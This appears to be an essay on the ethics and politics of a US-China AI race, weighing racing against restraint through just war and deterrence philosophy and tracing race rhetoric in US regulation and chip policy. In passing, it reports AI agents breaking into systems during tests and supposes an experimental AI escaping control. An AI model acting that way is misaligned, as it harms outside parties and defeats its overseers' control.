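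Suppose Washington thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that Beijing will deploy. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of governments that mean to deploy would agree to talks, and 95 per cent of those that don't. Beijing's agreement to talk should then lower Washington's estimate only to 61 per cent, not quite enough to change its decision. Perhaps 10 per cent of governments that mean to deploy would let foreign inspectors into their largest data centres, and 60 per cent of those that don't. If Beijing did so instead, Washington's estimate should fall to 24 per cent.

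The incident channel could be useful even if neither government trusts the other to hold back. Suppose an American company's agents broke into Chinese hospitals during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning could prevent a crisis. But someone has to notice the incident first, and Anthropic took more than six months to notice one of its own. Chinese officials would also have to believe the explanation, and a government that had launched a real attack could give the same one.

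Sharing methods for testing models may be hard. Hatz describes a study by Ding of nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals. For more complex technologies, sharing required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI poses the same difficulty, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may also show the other side how to get that help. Hatz also reports that Stafford and colleagues found that investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages countries to deploy immature systems sooner. A government that felt safer because it had a hotline might also deploy such systems too soon.

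Even so, modest talks can prepare for limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Officials who have spent years agreeing on definitions and handling false alarms are better placed to negotiate such an agreement, though the hotline didn't cause that one. The AI talks could begin by defining an incident, then move on to a trial inspection of one data centre in each country. A trial would reveal little and would test whether inspectors can do their work without learning secrets.

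The United States and China may not have nine years. Neither has publicly offered to limit what it builds if the other accepts the same limit and a way to check it. Until one makes such an offer and the other refuses, neither can show that it races because it has no alternative. A refusal would be much better evidence that racing is necessary than the suspicion both governments now rely on.

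## Whether a state may impose this risk on others

Even a government with no alternative to racing would have to justify endangering people in other countries. Philosophers have written little about AI races, so most of the useful arguments come from older and much larger debates about war, nuclear weapons and ordinary dangerous activities such as driving. Some of those arguments apply poorly to AI.

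### Comparing the outcomes

If only outcomes matter and everyone's interests count equally, racing has to prevent more harm than it causes. The fall in the chance of a rival's domination, times how bad that domination would be, must exceed the rise in the chance of catastrophe, times how bad the catastrophe would be. If domination is half as bad as catastrophe, for example, a 20-point fall in the chance of domination exactly offsets a 10-point rise in the chance of catastrophe. This table gives the break-even rise in other cases:

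| Fall in the chance of domination | Domination half as bad as catastrophe | A tenth as bad | A hundredth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 points | 5 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| 5 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |

Critics of nuclear weapons applied similar tests. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) recalls his estimate that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a United States that had given up its nuclear weapons. Measured by expected deaths, deterrence was better than disarmament only if war under deterrence was less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament. Lackey did not believe it was. Because this version of his test counts only deaths, it leaves out the harm that supporters of an AI race fear most.

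In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) argued that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, even if many people said they would rather be dead than red, because people who found life under Soviet rule unbearable could still choose to die, while people who wanted to live would have no choice in a nuclear war. He also argued that Soviet domination might be no worse than what many people outside the United States and Western Europe already lived under, some of them in countries that Washington effectively dominated.

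AI could change this comparison by making domination permanent. The Soviet Union collapsed five years after McMahan wrote, but a government with obedient machines might never collapse. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another thousand generations, and domination makes each life half as good. Three generations of domination would then destroy 0.15 per cent of the value that extinction would destroy, so reducing the chance of domination by 20 percentage points would offset only a 0.03-point increase in the chance of extinction. Permanent domination would destroy half the value, so the same reduction would offset a 10-point increase in the chance of extinction.

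These figures count it as a loss if future people are never born. McMahan thinks it is of the utmost moral importance that there be future generations, but others reply that people who never exist cannot be worse off for it. On that view, extinction is less bad relative to a long tyranny than these figures imply, so racing is easier to justify.

Nobody knows the real figures, and how much added risk of catastrophe a lower risk of domination can offset depends on which outcome you are unsure about. Suppose you think it equally likely that domination is half as bad as catastrophe or a hundredth as bad. If you are unsure about domination, because you don't know how long it would last, you can fix the badness of catastrophe at 100. Domination then scores either 50 or 1, averaging 25.5, so a fall of 20 percentage points in its chance offsets a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of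 catastrophe. If you are instead unsure about catastrophe, because you don't know how much future generations matter, you can fix the badness of domination at 1. Catastrophe then scores either 2 or 100, averaging 51, and the same fall offsets a rise of only about 0.4 percentage points.

The probabilities are no more reliable. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) points out that when experts state an exact probability, the possibility that they are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. If analysts say that racing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 20 points, the working estimate should be 2.9 points. Estimates of the danger from China need the same caution. The benefit and the danger must also come from the same forecast, so a supporter of racing can't combine the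 large benefit expected from fast progress with the small danger expected from slow progress.

Broome writes in *A small chance of disaster* (2013) that even a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, depending on how bad the disaster would be. This reasoning is harder to accept when the probability is extremely small. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020) that every theory of uncertain prospects does at least one of three unpleasant things: it recommends staking great gains at terrible odds on something enormous, gives up great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or lets A be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The case for forbidding racing therefore relies on a theory with serious drawbacks if it rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but it doesn't need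 such a theory if the estimated added risk is a percentage point or more.

Gregory Kavka, who defends some nuclear threats in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), proposed a rule that doesn't require multiplying probabilities by harms, which McMahan quotes as the "Disaster Avoidance Principle". Under this rule, someone who can rank the possible disasters and their probabilities but can't put reliable numbers on them should minimise the chance that any disaster happens. In the example above, racing lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 10, so it makes some disaster less likely overall. Kavka's rule would favour racing even if catastrophe were a hundred times as bad as domination.

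That is hard to accept when one of the disasters would leave nobody to recover from it. McMahan also doubts that anyone can apply the rule with rankings alone. You might be confident that holding back is more likely to lead to domination than racing is to lead to catastrophe. But you can't tell which policy has the lower total danger without also comparing the danger of domination that remains if you race with the danger of catastrophe that remains if you hold back.

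### Self-defence against a growing power

Many people think racing could be wrong even if a calculation favoured it. Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* that, in traditional just war theory, a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause, such as resisting aggression. A country can build AI without attacking anyone. But a government that says it must race to protect itself is claiming a right of self-defence, and philosophers have worked out fairly clear tests for such claims.

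*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) lists four conditions for justified defensive force that philosophers generally accept. The defender must face an unjustified threat. There must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the target's. The force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it.

A rival's growing power is not by itself a threat. In Book III of *The Law of Nations* (1758), Vattel held that a state may go to war against a neighbour only if the neighbour has both the power and the will to do harm. He admitted that states able to oppress others with impunity usually want to, and he allowed earlier action against a state that had already shown itself unjust or hungry for power. In his view, the right to forestall a danger grows with both its probability and its size, which is close to the modern idea of expected harm. But he wanted the worried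 state to first ask for an explanation and demand guarantees of good behaviour.

Both governments could cite Vattel. Washington can point to China's treatment of minorities and its pressure on Taiwan. Beijing can point to the White House's announced aim of "global dominance", which is clearer evidence of intent than anything the Chinese government has published about AI. Neither has publicly named guarantees that would satisfy it. Vattel was also writing about war, which is harsher than building software but usually spares countries that take no part.

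Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) sets a stricter test for striking first. The enemy must clearly intend to do harm, it must be actively preparing, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. In the AI race, the evidence of China's intentions and preparations is too weak today to meet the first two conditions. The third is the easiest to imagine being met, because a few months' delay could matter a great deal once an intelligence explosion had begun.

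Immanuel Kant thought that preparing for war was itself dangerous. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that states should eventually abolish standing armies, because an army that is always ready to fight alarms neighbouring states. They enlarge their own armies in response, until the expense makes a short war look cheaper than continued peace. He did not object to citizens training periodically to defend their country.

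Protecting AI models from thieves and power grids from hackers looks more like Kant's citizen militia, and a crash programme to build superintelligence looks more like his standing army. The programme is worse in one respect, because an experimental AI might escape before anyone had decided to use it, while soldiers can stay in their barracks for years. But Kant expected standing armies to be abolished gradually, so his argument doesn't require one country to disarm alone.

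Racing also has to be necessary. *Last Resort and Proportionality* defines a last resort as the least evil means of resistance, and adds that it must have a reasonable prospect of success. Suppose that better security and less vulnerable nuclear forces would cut the chance of domination by 15 percentage points without making AI any more dangerous, and that racing as well would bring the cut to 20. Racing should then be credited with only the extra 5 points, because a government could get the other 15 more safely. If racing also adds 10 points to the chance of catastrophe, it makes sense only if domination is more than twice as bad as catastrophe.

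Lazar's condition about whose interests to prefer is the hardest for a racing state to meet. An attacker has a weaker claim to protection because he is attacking, but a loss of control over AI would also kill people who have attacked no one, such as a nurse in Shanghai or a farmer in Kenya.

Kavka thinks people may sometimes put bystanders at risk. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure someone walking past. Staying to face the explosion would be more virtuous, but morality does not require it, and Kavka doubts it would even be more virtuous if your family were in the room. He concludes that groups have a stronger case than individuals for shifting risks onto others, because most members of a group are protecting one another.

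The example supports the case for a government that is trying to remove a danger. A government in the AI race is adding to the danger, like someone who makes more dynamite so that a rival won't have the most. Lackey warns against relying too heavily on this distinction, since someone who deflects a risk can do as much harm as someone who creates one. But Kavka also assumes that the gamble does more good than harm overall and is highly unlikely to hurt anyone. A 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of catastrophe would not meet that condition.

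A supporter of racing may answer that ordinary limits give way when the alternative is permanent tyranny. Walzer allows for such cases, but only when the danger is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He argues that Britain faced such a "supreme emergency" early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had almost no way to hurt Germany except by bombing its cities. He thinks most of the bombing came too late to be excused, because the Allies could by then win by other means.

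Permanent world dictatorship would be horrifying enough to count as an emergency that could excuse imposing this risk, but on present evidence it isn't imminent. Britain's wartime bombing of German cities is in one way harder to justify than racing to build AI, because British crews killed civilians deliberately and nobody building AI intends a catastrophe. But the bombing did not endanger people in distant countries such as Brazil, as an AI catastrophe could. The bombing also went on for years after the emergency that excused it had ended, and an AI programme with its own staff and budget could easily outlast its justification in the same way.

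### "If we don't, they will"

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do the job if he refused. Glover accepts that if refusing changes nothing, someone who judges actions by their results has no reason to refuse, and he has little patience with people who refuse only to keep themselves morally pure. But he thinks people use the excuse that someone else would do it too easily, forgetting side effects such as the influence of one person's refusal on others.

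Tiny harms can add up to a serious one. Glover imagines a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead of stealing a whole bowl. No villager can feel the difference any one bandit makes, yet all the villagers go hungry. A company that says its next model adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe is in much the same position as one of the bandits.

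The excuse works only if one country's dangerous project takes the place of another's. It fails if the project is an extra one. Suppose that any system built in a hurry has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a carefully built one has a 5 per cent chance:

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only the rival builds, in a hurry | 10% |
| Both build in a hurry, with independent risks | 19% |
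| This country hurries, comes first and the rival gives up | 10% |
| This country builds carefully, comes first and the rival gives up | 5% |

The claim that "if we don't build it, they will" means only that the rival will build something if left alone. The rival might not give up after losing, and in that case joining the race nearly doubles the danger. The 5 per cent case would be a positive reason to build first, but a country cutting corners on safety could not give that reason.

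If every developer accepted the excuse that a dangerous system would be released anyway, the least cautious one would decide for all of them. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that ten developers each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one of them releases it is then 65 per cent. If the others use the excuse to follow, their correct judgement that the system was dangerous makes no difference.

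Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if the excuse were valid, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two governments each built a system capable of killing everyone, neither could excuse itself by citing the other's system.

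But shared guilt doesn't settle what a government should do if its rival is certain to go ahead. If building a safer system first would stop the rival from building a worse one, it would be odd for the government to let the worse one be built just to keep its own record clean. Parfit also discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off. In that situation, a government that takes its rival's choice as fixed and asks only what it should do itself fails to consider what the two could do together, which is the most useful question.

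### People who never agreed

Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person still has to decide when it is wrong to risk killing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises this problem for strict moral rules. A ban on every act with any risk of killing would forbid driving to work, so people must be allowed to impose some risks on one another without asking.

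The size of the risk is one consideration. Lackey imagines a dictator who lets a hundred prisoners choose whether he executes one of them, picked by lot, or takes a 1 per cent chance of executing them all. Each prisoner faces the same danger either way. By the same reasoning, a policy that adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction is as dangerous to each of us as a policy certain to kill 82 million people picked at random from the whole world, which is almost seventy years of road deaths. No government would claim a right to kill that many people to keep its lead in a technology.

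It also matters whether the people at risk can impose similar risks in return. Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that this reciprocity makes a risk fair. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, but countries without nuclear weapons could not pose a similar threat to the nuclear powers. Lackey counted five nuclear powers with a third of the world's population. The United States and China together have about a fifth, so an AI race between them would endanger an even larger share of humanity that could not impose a similar risk in return.

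The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought a country making nuclear threats must be able to show the people it endangers that they benefit on the whole. Kavka calls this too strict. Quarantines don't benefit the people confined in them, and we allow cars without proving that every non-driver gains. He would ask only that the benefits to some groups sufficiently outweigh the losses to others.

Kavka's examples are less persuasive across borders. Somebody in quarantine can usually vote, go to court and expect the same protection when a neighbour falls ill. Someone without a car still benefits from deliveries and ambulances. A Kenyan has none of these protections against the US or Chinese government. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed a middle position, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.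 Such a system could cover many risks from AI if the countries creating them shared the resulting medicines and gave outsiders some say.

Racing is harder to justify by what the people put at risk would accept. If advanced AI would save ten million lives a year, a well-informed stranger who cared only about staying alive would refuse to get it a year sooner if that raised the chance of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. She might accept a larger risk if she feared Chinese domination enough, but many people outside the two countries don't fear it that much, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

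A state cannot be required to get everyone's consent, because one objector could then stop every power station on Earth. It can still publish its estimates of the danger, let foreign scientists check them, and give other countries a say in when to stop. Compensation, the usual remedy when a risk causes harm, would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would be left to receive it.

### How far loyalty to compatriots goes

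A government may care more about its own citizens than about foreigners, but how much more it must care to justify racing depends on the risk. Suppose Chinese domination would hurt only Americans and would be half as bad for each of them as death. Suppose also that racing lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points but raises the chance that everyone in the world dies by one point. There are about 340 million Americans and 7.9 billion other people, so the expected benefits of racing equal the expected harms if one American counts for about 2.6 foreigners. If racing raises the chance that everyone dies by five points, one American must count for about 23. If it raises that chance by ten points, favouring Americans cannot justify racing, because they gain nothing on balance.

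Many parents spend far more than 23 times as much on their own child as on a stranger's, and hardly anyone objects. But loyalty is a much better excuse for failing to help strangers than for harming them, so a parent may not poison a neighbour's well even to benefit their own child.

Describing a gamble as national defence can also make it sound braver than it is. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that compares the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" with a possible choice to "risk omnicide or lose". Most people admire soldiers for risking death for their country, but McMahan argues that each soldier may be willing to risk his own life only because others will survive if he fails. It does not follow that soldiers would all agree to risk everyone's life.

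Parfit found a further problem with loyalty when both sides practise it. Two parents who cannot communicate can each either save their own child from a harm or save the other's child from a greater harm. If both save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm, even though each parent has done what ordinary morality seems to require.

Two governments that race for their citizens' sake may be in the same position. Both peoples would be safer if both governments held back, provided that each government's restraint would protect the other's citizens more than racing protects its own. In that case, loyalty to its citizens gives each government a reason to work hard for an agreement, just as the loyal parents would want one.

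### What nuclear deterrence can justify

Nuclear deterrence already endangers people who never agreed to it, and many thoughtful people accept it as the lesser evil. If their reasons also applied to an AI race, the objections above would be too broad, because they would condemn deterrence as well.

Kavka argues that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. For example, a country might threaten to destroy its rival's cities if the rival attacks. Retaliating after its own destruction would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people to no purpose. But a sincere intention to retaliate would probably prevent the attack, and then the country would not have to act on that intention. Kavka's argument applies only if the attack would be terrible and unjust, the threat is very likely to work, a bluff probably would not, and the expected benefits far exceed the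 harms.

Unlike a nuclear threat, which succeeds if nobody fires the missiles, a race to build superintelligence succeeds if somebody builds the dangerous machine. Kavka's argument therefore doesn't directly support racing. It gives some support to a threat to race, in which a government promises to hold back if its rival does and to go ahead otherwise. The same reasoning might support a threat to bomb a rival's data centre, even if bombing it would be wrong.

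Kavka pointed out that a government that is both rational and moral can't sincerely intend to do what it knows it should not do, so to make such a threat sincerely, it might have to make itself less rational or less moral. A country that wanted to make its threat to race convincing could put reckless people in charge of its AI programme. This would be a very bad decision if the threat failed to deter its rival, and perhaps even if it succeeded.

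A state may have a better option than racing. Kavka discusses "existential deterrence", the idea that the ability to retaliate is enough to deter, whatever a government says or intends. Similarly, a country with spare data centres and experienced engineers could make a rival's sprint pointless without sprinting itself, but only while it could still catch up in time.

A common objection to deterrence has little force against racing. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan describes the argument that deterrence is wrong, even if nobody uses the weapons, because it involves an intention to use them immorally. He doesn't find this convincing, though he thinks there are other strong arguments against deterrence. People can race to build AI without intending any harm. The moral case against racing rests on the risk it imposes, which good intentions do not reduce.

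Even people who accepted deterrence often attached conditions. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops tolerated it only as a step towards disarmament. Kavka finds their position inconsistent, because they also seem to condemn any use of the weapons and to hold that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do. Walzer thought that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent and that states must keep looking for a way out. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) writes that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to lower it. None of these positions supports a government that treats winning as the goal.

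### Racing, keeping pace and holding back

These arguments apply differently to three policies. Full racing puts speed first. Keeping pace means staying close enough to the rival to prevent domination, while holding back systems that fail safety tests and offering to stop if the rival stops too. Unilateral restraint means slowing down regardless of what the rival does.

| Approach | Full racing | Keeping pace while seeking limits | Unilateral restraint |
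|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | Right only if it prevents enough domination for the danger it adds | Better if it gives most of the protection at much less risk | Best if the rival would slow down too, or if a second project adds a lot of danger |
| Self-defence | Wrong while safer defences would do | Defensible if the threat is real and the offer sincere | Always permitted towards outsiders |
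| "They will anyway" | No excuse if it adds to the rival's risk | A partial excuse, if it deters the rival | Right if it lowers the total risk |
| Consent and fairness | Very hard to justify to outsiders | Easier if they help to set the limits | Imposes the least on outsiders |
| Loyalty to compatriots | Supported only while citizens themselves gain | Supported | Doubtful if it leaves citizens exposed |
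| Ethics of deterrence | Little support | The closest match | Not required by Kavka |

Keeping pace is the best option overall, but governments could easily abuse the idea by claiming to keep pace while trying to stay slightly ahead. If both countries do this, they are racing, whereas two countries that want only to be level can both stop. A government that is sincere about keeping pace should be able to say in advance what it would stop building and what it would need to see from the other side first.

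A government can also reduce the risk it imposes by sharing what it learns about alignment, without slowing down or waiting for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so each has a reason to share. The main drawback is that some alignment methods also make AI more useful, which could help the rival catch up.

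Unilateral restraint is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. McMahan concluded that even unilateral nuclear disarmament would be better than the deterrence of the 1980s, but left open the possibility that keeping a much smaller arsenal might be better still. Similarly, someone could think that stopping AI development alone is better than racing at full speed, and that keeping pace is better than either. But a government that stops alone also imposes a risk on its own citizens, who may have elected it to protect them from China. It owes them the same honest account of the danger that it owes everyone else.

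## How talk of a race shapes policy

American leaders usually describe AI policy as a race with China, and citizens can judge whether the risks are worth taking only if that description is fair. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. They feared that it would discourage open debate and careful work on safety, and that it might start an actual race.

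Plenty of politicians mention China while opposing a regulation, but many of them would have opposed it anyway, so their statements are weak evidence that talk of a race shapes policy. A decision that changed after somebody raised the race would be better evidence, as would an experiment in which people changed their minds after hearing about it.

### The race as a case against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the race has become a central justification for regulating AI lightly. Abiri calls the belief behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each month gained does more for national security than any oversight could, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards.

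Abiri finds this reasoning throughout American politics and industry. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that America would beat China by innovating faster, and warned against "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. Even Anthropic, which supports some regulation, urged the government to remove procedural barriers to rapid deployment.

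The evidence that China has also sacrificed oversight is weaker. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped two demands from their draft rules for generative AI, a licence for every service and a guarantee that its output was true. But they kept security assessments and the political tests that models must pass before release, in which at least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The regulators softened a draft but did not dismantle oversight, so the word "mutually" in Abiri's title is an overstatement.

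Abiri writes that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and coming first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against the idea that a lead in AI lasts. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although private investment in AI was nearly twelve times as high in the United States as in China. More recent measurements also show followers only months behind, though none rules out a lasting lead after an intelligence explosion.

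Rapid copying has mixed implications for regulation. One country's rules can only briefly delay a dangerous ability if developers elsewhere would soon discover it themselves. But followers who rely on copying the leader will slow down when the leader does, so a rule that delays American laboratories shrinks their lead less than it seems to.

Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow developers is weaker. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual, and the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. However, the British regulator chose which firms to admit, and American drug reviews sped up partly because companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. Both are also comparisons of efficient regulation with slow regulation, when the relevant comparison is with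 no regulation. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors wanted clearer rules, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

China's rules for generative AI are a better test of whether regulation costs a country the race. Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. Carnegie reports that other companies also waited months, and that some switched from generative AI to industrial uses. The rules slowed developers at first, but Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while the rules were in force, so regulating AI does not necessarily mean losing the race. They might have narrowed it faster without the rules, but a safety test that took as long as China's political tests could at least prevent accidents.

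American opponents of AI regulation have cited both China's supposed lack of rules and its adoption of them as reasons not to regulate, which suggests that their objection has little to do with China. Transformer quotes David Sacks saying in January 2025 that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China had by then regulated generative AI for more than a year. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) recounts that one executive in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 warned against copying regulations because China had adopted them.

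### Decisions in Washington

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the construction of data centres, discourage state AI laws and get more AI into government, especially the military. It also recommended checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a biological weapon, and research into how AI models work. Talk of a race is therefore compatible with some safety measures, at least if they don't delay AI companies.

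State AI laws have been a frequent target of race rhetoric. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) contrasts this with a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy.

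It is reasonable to want a single national law, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with national ones. The Senate's vote also shows that lawmakers can hear the race argument and reject it.

California's experience is harder to interpret. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a state bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it regulated models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder safety law. The campaign may have influenced him, but there is little sign of it in his explanation.

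The best evidence that talk of a race affects policy is an executive order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026 but postponed. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for companies to show the government new models before releasing them, prompted by fears that systems like Anthropic's Mythos could threaten national security. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Trump said he postponed it because America was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

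In this case Trump changed his plans and gave the race as his reason, but he may have had others. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him not to sign. It also seems unlikely that a voluntary scheme would have made America lose its lead. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, so the argument delayed and perhaps altered it but did not stop it.

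Trump's statements about AI shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

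In May he would accept nothing that got in the way of America's lead, but in early November he set a much weaker condition, that America stay ahead. Suppose America is four months ahead and a safety test would delay its models by one month. The May condition would rule out the test because it would shorten the lead, while the November one would allow it because America would still be ahead. A president can therefore keep talking about winning while his policy on regulation changes a great deal.

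The framing can also influence people in China. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai just after the White House published the Action Plan, a Chinese participant said its opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for cooperation. These are anecdotes, but they describe the kind of damage to open debate that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

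### Selling chips and withholding them

Officials who agree that America must win have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to sell China advanced chips. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that American policymakers in 2021 and 2022 worried at first about anyone misusing advanced AI, then increasingly about China. The Biden administration then imposed chip controls. By the end of its term, officials were judging every AI policy by whether it kept China from getting ahead, according to an Axios report that Transformer cites.

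The Trump administration cited the same race when it loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a wider shift from withholding hardware to exporting the whole "American AI technology stack" (chips, data storage and models).

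There is evidence for both policies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, but that Chinese companies adapted. DeepSeek, for example, trained two of its best-known models on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

ICLE, an American law and economics centre, traces the disagreement over chip controls to different forecasts of how soon AI will transform the world. If it happens within two or three years, China will not have time to replace the chips it cannot buy, so the controls could matter enormously. If it takes much longer, the controls may mainly help Chinese chip makers by giving them customers. Calling the competition a race doesn't show which forecast is right.

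In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The United States may therefore let a Chinese company buy a chip but not rent one in another country. These positions are partly consistent because the H200 is older than the best chips in foreign data centres.

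The new rule could greatly slow Moonshot's releases. The company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If it released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each release still brought Moonshot equally close to the leaders, the rule would put it about three months further behind on average.

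That estimate comes from one company, which may be wrong about how well it could adapt. But if it is roughly right, it weakens the race argument against regulation, because a safety test that delayed every American release by a month would use up only a third of the time gained from the chip rule. Someone who wants an American lead could therefore support both the chip rule and the safety test.

The goal of winning can be used on either side of most disputes about AI policy:

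| Policy | How it might help America win | How it might help America lose |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to China | Chinese developers go on depending on American technology | Chinese laboratories get the computing power they lack |
| Testing models before release | Officials find weaknesses before an enemy can exploit them | Companies release their models later |
| Letting anyone download American models | More of the world builds on them | Chinese laboratories learn from them |
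| Admitting Chinese researchers | American laboratories gain talent | A few researchers may pass on secrets |

Some critics think policies for winning the race are incompatible with safety policies. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips, while many people at leading AI companies want an international effort to slow AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls it incoherent to combine these positions, because a slowdown would need China's help. But Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, and the United States negotiated missile limits with Moscow during that time.

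### Who promotes the race

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines how technology companies and investors have used the race to influence American policy. Lu's related article in Transformer gives many examples. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

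Some of these companies sell AI to the armed forces. Scale AI and Palantir, which makes data software for governments, cited China when they pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. This doesn't prove their lobbying caused the increase, since generals had their own reasons to want AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that companies may also gain support from other governments that hope to compete.

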